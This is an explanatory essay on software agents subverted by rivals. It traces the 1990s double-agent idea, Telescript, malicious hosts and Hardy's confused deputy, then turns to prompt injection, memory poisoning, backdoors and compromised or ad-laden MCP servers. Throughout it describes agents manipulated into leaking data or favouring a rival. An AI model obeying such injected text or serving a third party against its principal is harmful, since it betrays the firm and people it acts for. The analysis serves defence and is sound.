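# Delegating tasks to software agents that a rival can subvert: double agents, compromised intermediaries and betrayed trust

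## Delegating a task to a software agent

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for someone by choosing and taking actions itself. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority and access to carry it out. For example, an agent given the task of cutting a firm's shipping costs decides which invoices to open, which carriers to write to and when to stop. With most other software, such as a spreadsheet, the user chooses each action.

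Anyone who delegates a task to a software agent risks having it done badly. A less familiar risk comes from a rival, a party that gains when the agent acts against its principal. The rival may have supplied the agent, may corrupt it later, or may control something it depends on. This idea predates current technology. In a scenario recorded in 1995, a rival's agent gives good advice until its user relies on it, and then does damage.

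What counts as an agent has been in dispute for about thirty years. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal definition to separate agents from programs in general. Croft (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents*, defined an agent as one with authorisation to act for another, and called its discretion to make decisions and commit resources for a client "delegacy". Lewis and Milewski (1997), in *Delegating to software agents*, contrasted delegation with the older arrangement in which people do the work themselves with computer tools. In delegation, a person entrusts the task to an autonomous system, then monitors and evaluates its performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, uses a working description of an agent as a system that pursues goals for a user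 using external tools. These definitions agree that an agent has discretion and that its authority comes from somebody else, which are the points that matter for the question of disloyalty.

### The model and the loop around it

Most agents today run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A language model cannot send an email or look up a stock level by itself. A second program, the harness, runs the tools that do these things, stores the agent's memory and assembles the text that the model receives at each step.

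For example, a pump manufacturer might leave its routine buying to a purchasing agent. The agent reads mail from suppliers and consults an adviser agent, run by an outside company, about prices. An adviser agent is one whose information or recommendations another agent uses. The purchasing agent can place orders of up to $10,000 each without approval, and a human buyer reviews the week's orders on Friday afternoon.

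On Monday the harness sends the model text containing the firm's standing instructions, the task (keep three weeks' supply of bearings in stock) and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a request to use the stock-level tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result, nine days' supply, to the end of the text, and sends the full text back. The model next requests the mailbox, which contains a supplier's quote of $8.40 a bearing. It then requests the adviser agent's opinion, which is "fair, and likely to rise". Finally it requests an order for 1,000 bearings. The harness places the order because its $8,400 total is under the limit. This loop of reading, choosing and acting continues until the model reports that the task is finished or the harness reaches a cap on time or length.

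Each tool in the list is ordinary code with a name and a description. A firm can write its own tools, or it can connect the agent to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced this open standard in November 2024. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that many of the most useful MCP servers are open-source projects controlled by third parties whom the user has no particular reason to trust. A firm can instead use a server that a known organisation runs remotely, which is about as trustworthy as that organisation. If the pump maker gets its ordering tool from either kind of server, someone outside the firm maintains the code that its orders pass through.

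A language model retains nothing from one run to the next, so the harness stores notes as the agent's memory and later puts them back into the text the model reads. A note that a certain supplier always delivers on time may sway a decision long after the email it came from is gone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent with one corrupt note can go on acting on a false premise indefinitely.

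The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and access tokens that open the mailbox and the ordering system. According to Unit 42, agents generally have to act with their user's permissions, and it is hard to work out afterwards whether a person or an agent did something. The supplier treats an order from the purchasing agent as an order from the firm.

This loop creates a weakness. The firm's instructions, the supplier's email and the adviser agent's opinion all reach the model as text, and nothing in the design of a language model reliably separates instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting instructions in the second kind of text, which the model then follows. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that cause an email agent to collect sensitive messages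 from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A sentence in a supplier's quotation could do the same to the pump maker. Unit 42 judges that filters can catch most such attempts, but that no present method blocks all of them with certainty.

### Access, judgement and unchecked time

The pump maker has handed over three separate things, and it could have given much of one and little of another.

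An agent's access is everything it can read, change and send. A rival that subverts the agent gets this access without having to break into the firm's systems itself. From the mailbox alone, a competing pump maker would learn what the firm pays, how much it buys and which supplier is about to lose its business. The agent's power to write messages and place orders is even more useful to the rival. Unit 42 lists what an attacker can do by controlling an agent with an employee's privileges, including sending fraudulent messages, altering approvals and permissions, copying data out and approving wrong payments. The severity depends heavily on how much access the principal grants. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the same injected instruction may do little in a closed-off environment with a few narrow tools, but may leak data or alter systems where the agent has broad access to files and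 stored credentials.

Judgement is harder to restrict. The purchasing agent decides which quotation is good, which supplier is dependable and whether to buy now or wait, and a rival who can influence those decisions can harm the firm without any forbidden action. Suppose the fair price of a bearing is $8.00, but the adviser agent is colluding with the supplier and says that $8.40 is fair. The firm overpays by $400 on an order of 1,000 bearings, or by $4,000 a month if it places ten such orders. Access controls would not catch this, because each order is genuine, within the limit and placed by an agent with full authority to do so.

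An overpriced order would not prove interference either. Agents make harmful mistakes without attackers, partly because a language model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions. Unit 42 suspects that such accidents may be a bigger problem than malicious use. This helps the rival, because a principal who is used to occasional poor decisions will tend to mistake one caused by the rival for another accident.

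Unchecked time is the interval between an action and the first moment when someone able to object looks at it. In the example, it runs from Monday to Friday. A rival can use the interval to repeat a profitable action, finish one that nobody can undo, or disappear. The $10,000 limit applies to each order but doesn't restrict how many orders the agent may place before Friday. Twenty in one afternoon could total $200,000. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that agents typically take a fraction of the time people need on the tasks they complete. An agent can therefore take more actions in an unchecked afternoon than a human clerk could.

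The interval continues even after somebody becomes suspicious. The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) reports a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Only 10 per cent thought that their organisation could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent within one to two hours. Dataiku, which sells an AI platform, commissioned the survey. The answers are executives' estimates of their own firms rather than the results of timed drills, though executives have little reason to understate how quickly their firms could respond.

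The Frontier Model Forum suggests that people who click through one approval request after another may create only an illusion of oversight. Some firms deliberately remove the human and let an agent change live systems based on automated tests. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) found that fewer firms allowed this, or planned to within a year, in VentureBeat's August survey than in its July survey. A one-month shift in a survey is weak evidence that practice has changed, but it does suggest that these firms are still deciding how long to leave agents unsupervised.

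### How much principals delegate now

Many large firms have moved past trials of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, August 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. In November 2026 PYMNTS, a business news and research outlet, reported that nearly all the large US companies it studied used agents, but most would only let them read company directories. The pump maker gives its agent more authority than these companies would, because the agent has standing permission to spend money.

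METR has the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then give the tasks to an AI agent and calculate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. This length refers to the time a human would need, not the time the agent runs. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its current tasks.

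The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results a computer can check, and a 50 per cent horizon means that agents fail half the time at that length. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can be left alone with any two-day task. METR has since extended the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle far shorter tasks in practice than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. His case rests on those two companies because he had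 little comparable data from Anthropic.

For a principal worried about rivals, the difference between work that can be checked and work that requires judgement matters more than the exact number of hours. A firm can test a program as soon as the agent writes it, but it won't find out whether the agent chose the right bearing supplier until the agent has made several more such choices.

### The principal-agent problem, with a rival in it

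Economists study delegation between people as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ from the owner's and whose conduct the owner cannot fully observe. The owner may not see how hard the manager works, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. The owner may also have hired the manager without knowing how able or honest they were, which economists call hidden information or adverse selection. The classic remedy is a contract that pays by results. The contract must make the manager prefer taking the job to refusing it, and must make acting as the owner wishes the manager's best option once hired. But results depend on luck as well as effort, and a manager who bears all of that risk will want extra pay for it. The owner therefore usually accepts a contract under which the manager does somewhat less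 than the owner would like, and also spends some money on monitoring.

A hostile third party makes delegation harder. A manager who is idle may lose a sale by avoiding work, but gains nothing from the loss itself. A rival wants the loss, or something it can get only at the principal's expense. The damage from idleness is more or less accidental, whereas a rival can choose the order and the week in which a bad decision will do the most damage.

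Pay by results is also much less effective, because a software purchasing agent draws no salary. The pump maker can instead write a penalty into its contract with the company that supplies the agent. If that company cares only about its expected profit, the penalty will deter it from accepting a rival's offer when *pF* > *B*, where *p* is the chance that the pump maker detects the betrayal and can prove it, *F* is the penalty and *B* is what the rival offers. With a one-in-ten chance of detection and proof and an offer of $50,000, the penalty has to exceed $500,000. The pump maker does not know *B*, however, and *p* may be very small for tilted judgement. Nor does the penalty deter an outsider who hides an instruction in an email, since the outsider has not signed the contract.

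Most owners judge most managers by their track record, and a run of mediocre months reveals a lazy one. But a rival can let an agent it has subverted do excellent work for as long as necessary, since every good month gives the principal a reason to raise the order limit, seek fewer second opinions and check the orders less often.

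## The double agent imagined in the early 1990s

A business school student described this patient strategy more than thirty years ago, after hearing Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, talk about software agents that gather information for their users. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, reported his reaction in *Life on the Screen* (1995, p. 100). Elon University reproduces the passage in a database of 1990s predictions.

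The student assumed that agents would communicate and advise one another. A rival corporation could then program an agent to give "very good advice for a time", until the user's own agent came to rely on it. The rival would wait for a critical moment, after the user had delegated a lot of responsibility to their own agent. Then the rival's agent "would be able to hurt you badly". He expected the Internet to become a site for intelligence and counterintelligence operations.

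Only the book has a firm date. Maes gave the talk before the book came out, but Turkle does not say when. Elon University's database dates the prediction to 1 January 1995. This looks like a placeholder, because the database gives the same date to other passages from the book and to magazine pieces from that year.

A double agent is an agent that appears to serve a principal while serving that principal's rival. In the student's story, the user never deals with the double agent directly. If the pump maker were the victim, the double agent would be the outside adviser on bearing prices, and the firm's own purchasing agent would stay honest. A buyer who inspected the purchasing agent would find nothing wrong except that it had taken bad advice. A later passage of Turkle's book, also in the Elon University database, suggests why users might overlook the adviser. She noticed that people tended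 to imagine a single "superagent", like a butler, even when the intelligence came from a system with many parts.

Turkle thought that the word "agent" had made the student think of espionage. On her reading, he was worried about industrial espionage, not machine intelligence in the abstract. Other critics of the decade had different fears. Rushkoff (1998), in *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*, worried that an agent that learned a person's tastes would take away part of the person. The student's double agent could be a simple program with one rule for when to stop giving good advice. It wouldn't need to learn anything about its victim's character or have wishes of its own, because the hostile intention belongs to the company that wrote it.

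### How Maes expected users to come to trust an agent

Maes had thought hard about trust, but mainly as something a well-meaning designer has to earn. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on her July 1994 article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists two problems she posed. One was competence, or how an agent gets the knowledge to decide when and how to help. The other was how to make users comfortable delegating tasks to it.

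She saw problems with two existing approaches. In the first, users wrote their own rules, for sorting mail for instance, so the results depended on their skill as programmers. In the second, experts built the knowledge in beforehand. This took a huge amount of work, the knowledge could not change afterwards, and users were left with a program written by somebody else, whose limits they might not know.

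Maes's alternative was an agent that started with very little knowledge and learned on the job. Turkle, in another Elon University extract, describes a mail agent that tracked which messages its user threw away, opened first or filed. After watching the user for a while, it became reasonably competent. The user corrected it through feedback and could set how certain it had to be before it suggested anything. A cartoon face might show whether the agent was working, had a suggestion or lacked information. Maes said that users "gradually build up a trust relationship" with such agents, much as they would with a new human assistant, and most quickly when an agent could explain its decisions. In a 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University excerpts, she said, "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time."

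Learning also took time. A new agent had no examples to learn from, and even an experienced one might meet a situation it had never seen. Maes's remedy was to let agents ask other agents for advice, the practice that the student seized on. *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) describes a test of this with mail agents belonging to two users, called Calvin and Hobbes. It reports that help from a peer enabled an inexperienced agent to make accurate predictions with high confidence as soon as Calvin switched it on. Each time Calvin did something with his mail, his agent also revised how far it trusted Hobbes's agent. The paper omitted its results on trust in several peers at once for lack of space.

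So trust grew at two levels. Calvin trusted his agent because its suggestions had been right, and his agent trusted its peer for the same reason. The student's double agent exploits both kinds of trust by giving good advice at first. Feedback from the user and a score kept by the user's agent would both confirm that advice, and an explanation of each recommendation might well be sound too, but none of these checks measures the double agent's loyalty to the user.

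Mail also gives quicker feedback than buying, because Calvin's next click showed whether a prediction was right. A score can stay high even after a disastrous error. Suppose the purchasing agent rates its adviser by the share of opinions that proved correct. The adviser gives 40 sound opinions on orders of $8,000 each and then a ruinous one on a $400,000 contract. It still scores 40 out of 41, or about 98 per cent, because the score weights every opinion equally, while the rival cares only about the last. Game theorists study this as building a reputation in order to exploit it.

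### Telescript and its safeguards

General Magic, a software company in California, took a different approach to agents and paid much more attention to strangers. *Have data, will travel*, an article in *The Economist* of 14 May 1994 that Elon University attributes to David S. Bennahum, describes the company's system, Telescript. Earlier agents moved information and sometimes started a program already on a distant computer. A Telescript agent was a program that could stop on one computer, travel to another and resume where it had left off. Such programs became known as mobile agents.

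Mobile agents were attractive partly because they could reduce the number of messages sent over a network. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996), written for General Magic, gives the example of a user who wants to delete old files from a distant server. If the user's computer directs the work remotely, it sends one request for the list of files and one for each of the *n* files to delete. Each request gets a reply, so the job takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 202 messages for 100 files. An agent sent to the server in a single message can do the whole job there. Connections were slow and expensive at the time, so sending fewer messages saved time and money.

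General Magic wanted such agents to go shopping. In the electronic marketplace that White imagined, an agent would enter a "place" run by a ticket seller, meet the seller's resident agent and buy theatre seats. To do that it would need money or credit and, as the *Economist* article put it, some kind of power of attorney. The company therefore proposed several safeguards:

- *Isolation.* An agent could run only inside the Telescript system. On a computer without it, the agent was meaningless data and could not spread like a virus.
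- *Digital fingerprints.* With encryption technology licensed from RSA Data Security, agents were to vouch for their masters' identity and prove that nobody had corrupted them.
- *Authorities.* Every agent carried the verified name of the person or organisation it represented, which it could neither hide nor falsify.
- *Permits.* A user could limit what an agent was able to do and how much it could use. The agent could read its permit but not extend it.
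- *Teleclicks.* Each agent had a fixed supply of these units to spend on processing and services, and it died when they ran out.

This was a serious attempt at security, and parts of it would still be sensible, but it mostly protected computers from visiting agents and users from runaway bills. The pump maker could use a verified name to identify who ran an adviser agent, and a permit to cap what its own agent could lose by following the advice, but it could not tell from either whether the advice was honest. The *Economist* article expressed doubts even about the isolation, remarking that hackers might disrupt the plan.

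### Five premises and the objections to them

The student's scenario depends on five premises:

1. Agents take advice from other agents.
2. A rival can supply an adviser without the user recognising it.
3. Good advice creates reliance.
4. Delegation grows with reliance.
5. The rival can choose the damaging moment.

He states all of these more or less openly except the rival's disguise, which the term "double agent" implies. The plot depends on every one of them, so a designer in 1995 could have stopped it by making any one of them false. The designs of the time included some kind of answer to most of them.

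Agents could work without taking advice. *Have data, will travel* reports that some designers preferred agents that did only what people specifically told them to do, and General Magic was building such a system. Even Maes's agents mostly exchanged information with those of colleagues, and a firm could have limited its agents to internal advice. But buyers often want advice because nobody in their firm has the answer. The article also predicted that agents would cooperate more as their numbers grew. It described a group of agents monitoring AT&T's share price together and separating only when their instructions about buying or selling differed. The assumption that agents would take outside advice seems safe for tasks that require outside knowledge.

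Telescript's authorities are the best contemporary objection to the idea of an unrecognised rival. White claimed that they precluded anonymity. An agent had to prove whom it represented before it could enter a part of the network run by someone else, and any agent could refuse to meet agents of certain authorities. The pump maker could have told its agent to ignore every adviser belonging to a competing pump maker. This would have stopped a careless rival, but a careful one would have paid an existing consultancy or set up a company with an inconspicuous name. The system would then have correctly identified the consultancy or company, but not the rival behind it.

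Maes's agents could lose trust in a peer as well as gain it, and notes on interface agents from the University of Calgary add that learning agents come to trust some advisers more than others for particular classes of situation. An excellent record on junk mail would not make an adviser more trusted on contracts. A rival would therefore have to give good advice on the same sort of question that it later means to answer badly, which would take longer but is still possible. Users may alsorely on agents too readily. The computer scientist and essayist Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, argued that people defer more to a program once somebody calls it "smart" and "autonomous". In his experience, computers produced the best results for users who took an antagonistic attitude towards them. If he was right, users would already rely on an agent to some extent before the rival had given any good advice.

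Delegation need not grow with reliance either, because a person has to decide to extend it. A Telescript permit stayed the same however well the agent performed. The pump maker could be happy with its agent for ten years and still cap each order at $10,000. This objection is stronger than the one from verified names because it holds even if nobody ever identifies the rival. However, a firm that never extends its agent's authority gets less work out of it, and so gives up much of what agents were for in exchange for safety. MIT News reported in 1995 that Maes expected users to control their computers less closely and delegate many tasks, because an interface that needed a click for nearly every action had become unwieldy.

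The premise most open to doubt is that the rival can choose when to strike. An adviser answers only when another agent asks it something. It can't see the client's order book, so it may never hear about the contract that matters, or may waste its one betrayal on a trivial purchase. Still, a question can reveal a good deal. The MIT group's agents turned to their peers when they met a situation that was new to them, which the designers called "desperation communication". An adviser that receives such a request can infer that the asker has little experience with which to judge the reply. If the request also mentions the size of the order, the double agent has most of what it needs. The rival can therefore wait for a damaging moment, though it probably can't choose the worst one.

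### Bribed, kidnapped and robbed agents

A rival could instead target the user's own agent. Several writers in and around *Wired* magazine discussed that possibility at about the same time. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the Media Lab, titled a 1995 column "000 000 111 – Double Agents", after the binary for James Bond's 007. However, the part that Elon University excerpts is about privacy and never mentions an adviser that betrays its user. In it, Negroponte distinguished agents that stay at home, on a wrist or in a pocket from agents that live on the Net and carry messages. The home agents could receive broadcast information while remaining more or less sealed. Those on the Net had to be tamper-proof and protected from "agent-napping". He predicted that courts would one day agonise over whether agents could testify against their users.

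In a 1994 essay, also at Elon University, Negroponte had compared agents to the butlers and maids who testify against former employers. He observed that the most trusted agents are by definition the ones that know most about their users. Negroponte feared that a trusted agent would reveal this knowledge, whereas the student feared how it would act. Maes's design exposes the user to both risks, because an agent becomes competent by watching the user for hours and gathers information about them in the process.

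In a 1995 essay that Elon University records, Tim Barkow, a production editor at *Wired*, imagined an agent simply being robbed. A user gives the agent $50 to buy a pair of loafers, and somebody's virus intercepts the agent and steals the money. Barkow did not expect the user to get it back.

Lanier thought the threat would come from advertisers. If people saw the world through agents, he wrote in *Agents of Alienation*, advertising would become "the art of controlling agents, through bribing, hacking, whatever", with an arms race between armoured agents and advertising agencies full of hackers. In a later essay, *My Problem with Agents*, he predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies". They might break into agents or, more subtly, learn how agents worked inside and design offers that attracted them, as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people without that knowledge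 would attract no agents and become invisible.

The softer method is in some ways more worrying than the student's plot, because it requires no disguise or long period of good behaviour and involves no single moment of betrayal that someone might notice afterwards. A supplier that knows how the purchasing agent weighs quotations can win orders at $8.40 a bearing for years. The supplier depends on that knowledge, though, and a firm could keep the agent's method secret or change it from time to time.

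Lanier listed corruption among the merely practical problems with agents. His main objection, and the one that angered him, was that people make themselves stupid so that agents will look clever. He reported that Negroponte called it irresponsible to make this argument in public. He also complained that believers answered every specific criticism by postulating better agents. On corruption, that reply had some force in the mid-1990s, because hardly any agents existed and nobody had yet shown that better ones couldn't resist it. Security researchers soon began to work out which defences were possible.

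### An agent on a rival's machine

The student's story left out a weakness of mobile agents. To visit a shop, an agent has to run on the shop's computer (the host), and the computer's owner can read and alter the agent. Researchers called this the malicious-host problem.

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) uses two competing airlines to show how a rival can subvert an agent. A customer's agent looks up flights on the first airline's computer and stores the fares. It then moves to the second airline's computer, looks up fares there, compares the two airlines and books the better flight. But the second airline can change the stored fares, or make the agent skip straight to the step where it books with the second airline. If the second airline is cheaper, the first can change the number of seats the agent will request from two to 100. The agent then fills the second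 airline's flight with false reservations, and later customers have to fly with the first.

The second airline does not need to win the agent's trust, because it corrupts the comparison after the agent has gathered honest information. The customer sees only a sensible-looking booking. Farmer and his colleagues at the MITRE Corporation concluded that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral host, such as the customer's own machine or a travel agency's. They also recommended using cryptography to seal the parts of an agent that should not change, such as the number of seats.

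Another of their examples is closer to a double agent. A security team sends an agent to collect information from a computer that may be under attack and bring it home. The intruder who controls that computer swaps the home and target addresses in the agent's memory and sends the agent back. The agent now collects information from the team's own machine and delivers it to the intruder. The intruder has changed the agent's state, meaning its stored values and its position in the program, but not its code. Prompt injection similarly changes the text that a language model reads without changing the model itself.

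Farmer and colleagues sorted the possible defences by difficulty. Digital signatures could already show who wrote an agent, who sent it and whether anyone had altered its code. Willing hosts could encrypt agents in transit. Telescript's fingerprints therefore rested on sound methods for checking identity and code, but they could not by themselves prove that an agent was uncorrupted, because an agent's state has to change as it travels.

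The three thought that, with further research, designers could create safer programming languages and let a sender give an agent more authority in some situations than in others. Designers could also have each host test an arriving agent's state before running it. In a companion paper that year, Farmer and colleagues called this test "state appraisal" and proposed an architecture that included it. The test would catch a booking for 100 seats if the agent's maker had included a rule against large bookings, but it would not detect that a competitor had raised a fare by $30.

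They judged other protections impossible in ordinary commercial use. A sender could not make sure that a competitor's host would run the agent correctly, run it to the end or send it to the right place next. Checking the results afterwards was normally hopeless, since a sender who already knew the right answer would not have needed to send the agent. A suspicious sender could dispatch test agents with predictable results, but clever cheaters would probably escape detection for a long time because, as in the student's double-agent example but with a computer in place of the adviser, they would design their tampering to matter only in odd but important circumstances.

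An agent also could not carry a secret key or a credit card number for use on a host its sender did not trust, so the three expected agents to make reservations and leave payment to the user. In *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, Yee (1997) agreed that software agents could not keep cryptographic keys secret from a malicious server. He thought the integrity of an agent's calculations was perhaps even more important than their privacy, and noted that most researchers had concentrated on protecting the server.

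Cryptographic work published in 1998 showed that this view of secrecy was too pessimistic. Many people had reasoned that a host must be able to understand a program in order to run it. In fact a host can carry out some calculations on encrypted numbers without learning what they are. Suppose that the pump maker ranks quotations by the score

*s* = 10*p* + 3*d*,

where *p* is the price, *d* is the delivery time in days, and a lower score is better. It doesn't want suppliers to learn the weights 10 and 3. It encrypts them as E(10) and E(3), using a scheme in which anyone can combine E(*u*) and E(*v*) to obtain E(*u* + *v*) without decrypting either. By repeating that step, a host can also turn E(*u*) into E(*ku*) for any whole number *k* it knows. A supplier that offers a price of 84 and delivery in 9 days can therefore calculate E(10 × 84 + 3 × 9), which is E(867). It sends this back, and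 the pump maker, which alone holds the key, reads 867. The supplier has done the arithmetic but hasn't learned the weights.

The 1998 work covered functions that a host can compute as polynomials. It also described a way for an agent to sign its output securely, which the earlier view had ruled out too. This helped firms worried about Lanier's counter-agent agencies, because a supplier could no longer read the agent's preferences directly from its code. But the supplier could still lie about its delivery time or refuse to run the agent.

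Computing with encrypted functions has a larger limitation for an agent that is supposed to act. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* explains that the technique works only when the sender alone learns the result and the host notices nothing, but an agent that buys a ticket has to tell the airline which flight to book. If the host is to receive any output, the paper argues, the sender needs at least minimal trust in a third party. Other researchers had proposed tamper-proof hardware on every host for this purpose. The paper instead proposed an independent service, similar to the neutral host of 1996 but requiring much less trust. In a 2003 survey of whether mobile agents could make secure purchases, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle still judged untrusted hosts to be the hardest problem to solve.

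## How an agent can come to serve a rival

In the student's story, the rival never tampers with the user's own agent. In the 1996 example of the security team, the intruder made the team's agent work for him by swapping two addresses in it. The user needs a different adviser, while the team needs to repair its agent, though both victims might say that an agent had betrayed them.

Three questions help to separate such cases. Who directs the agent? Since when? Does it act against its principal's instructions, or does it follow them as far as it can while something misleads it? The answers distinguish five cases:

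| Case | Who directs the agent | Since when | What happens to the principal's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted agent | The rival | The start | The agent acts against them |
| Turned agent | The rival | The moment the rival redirected it | The agent acts against them |
| Confused deputy | The principal, apart from a request that an outsider slips in | Only while it handles that request | The agent uses its authority for the outsider as if the principal had wanted this |
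| Honest agent behind a compromised intermediary | The principal | Throughout | The agent follows them, but the intermediary falsifies what it receives or alters what it sends |
| Conflicted agent | The principal, within limits set by a supplier whom someone else pays | As long as the payments last | The agent mostly follows them, but leans towards whoever pays |

Planted and turned agents are both double agents and may behave identically on the day of the damage, but the difference affects how a firm recovers. If a rival turned the pump maker's purchasing agent in June, the firm can go back to the version it ran in May and can probably trust the spring's orders. If the rival supplied the agent, no clean version exists and the firm has to check every order since the first day. Testing the agent before adopting it may not help, because the agent could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour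 that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that a backdoor can lie dormant during evaluation.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a supplier's email asks the purchasing agent to attach the lowest competing quotation. The supplier has no right to see that quotation, but the agent has access to it and sends it. The agent then goes on buying bearings as the firm wishes. If the email had instead put a note in the agent's memory to prefer this supplier from now on, the supplier would have turned the agent. *Cyber Pulse*, a Microsoft security report, reports that the company's staff have already found several actors corrupting the memory of AI assistants to steer their later answers. Prompt injection can therefore produce either a confused deputy or a turned agent, depending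 on how much of the agent's later conduct the outsider controls.

An intermediary is a service or program that carries messages or actions between an agent and the people or systems it works with. If the pump maker's ordering tool changes the delivery address on an order, the agent's record will still show the right one. The tool might instead leave the order unchanged but send a copy to a competitor. Similarly, postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, secretly sent out copies of its users' messages. Inspecting the agent would not reveal either problem, so the firm would have to compare what the agent sent with what the supplier received, and find out who else received a copy.

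In the student's scenario, the adviser is planted, because the rival directed it from the beginning and its good advice was part of the plan. The user's agent is loyal but misled. It resembles the honest agent behind a compromised intermediary, except that the adviser makes up false information instead of altering someone else's. The user's agent isn't a confused deputy, because it never carries out a request for the rival.

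The answer to "since when?" would be different if an honest consultancy had run the adviser for two years and the rival had then bought the consultancy. The adviser would be a turned agent, and its good record would be real evidence of how it used to behave. The client would see the same record in both versions of the story.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy (1988) named that case in *The Confused Deputy* and explained it with what he called a "nearly true story". The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. They could also ask for debugging output and name the file to put it in.

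The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. It collected statistics about which features of the programming language people used and saved them in STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it write over the billing records because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and Tymshare lost the records.

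Hardy found a flaw in each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but that name did not exist when programmers wrote this part of the compiler, and some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write it to BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare granted the licence, and noticing the problem would have required somebody to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

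In his diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It was supposed to write statistics with Tymshare's authority and debugging output with the customer's, but it could not tell the operating system which authority to use. The customer's request contained only a file name. The authority came from the compiler's licence, so the compiler applied its full permissions to any file the customer named.

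Tymshare fixed the problem by letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler asked to open BILL with the customer's authority, the operating system would now refuse. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities covered things other than files. The rules for opening a file had also been growing more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they required fourteen "ands" and "ors".

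Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and permit the holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output file. A customer with no right to change BILL couldn't supply a capability for it. The compiler wouldn't need to check any names, because the authority to use a file would arrive with the request. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS used capabilities, so he had an interest in recommending them, but his diagnosis of the Tymshare case doesn't depend on how good KeyKOS was.

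Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) applies Hardy's term to AI agents that attackers manipulate into misusing their broad privileges. The comparison is good, but capabilities would help the pump maker less than they would have helped Tymshare. The compiler used separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could assign a capability to each. The purchasing agent needs to read all the quotations and write to all the suppliers for a single legitimate task, and its language model receives the firm's instructions and the suppliers' emails as one text. Capabilities could stop the agent from reading the payroll files, but not from telling one supplier another's price.

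### Agents whose suppliers earn money from someone else

The supplier of a conflicted agent usually wants to keep its users reasonably satisfied so that they come back. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of a shopping site that charges sellers a share of the price, and so earns more when customers buy more expensive versions of a product. A customer who wants affordable headphones can add a price cap to her search, which can work because she and the site both want a sale. The site may respond by trying to infer what she originally wanted, and each side then has to reason about the other's strategy. A principal has much less leverage over a rival that profits from the principal's loss.

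Some of the tools that agents use already have such conflicts. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57 per cent. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads in the test, the operator had inserted the ads itself. Only 9.3 per cent of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and users see that label only if the agent's model passes it on. The ads also depended on what the user seemed to want. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.938, on a scale from 0 (no ads in common) to 1 (identical ads). Changing only the intent, usually by adding a wish to buy, reduced the overlap by 0.40.

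These figures are a lower bound, partly because another 159,724 servers required credentials, but they are better evidence of motive than of harm. Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues traced to operators were affiliate links, which can earn the operator a commission on results it might have returned anyway. They found only nine servers where operators added sponsored items, which can change the results an agent receives.

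*CAVEAT* (2026) used a test shop to measure how much a seller can influence a buying agent. When the shop did not interfere, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, bought the best product every time. That rate fell to 63.3 per cent when the shop put products it preferred in sponsored slots near the top of the results, and to 75 per cent when it changed only the default ranking and recommendations. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 in 60 attempts to 48 in 60. The agent was working for the buyer throughout, but the shop's interests conflicted with the buyer's. The sponsored slots were labelled, so disclosure alone did not protect the buyer.

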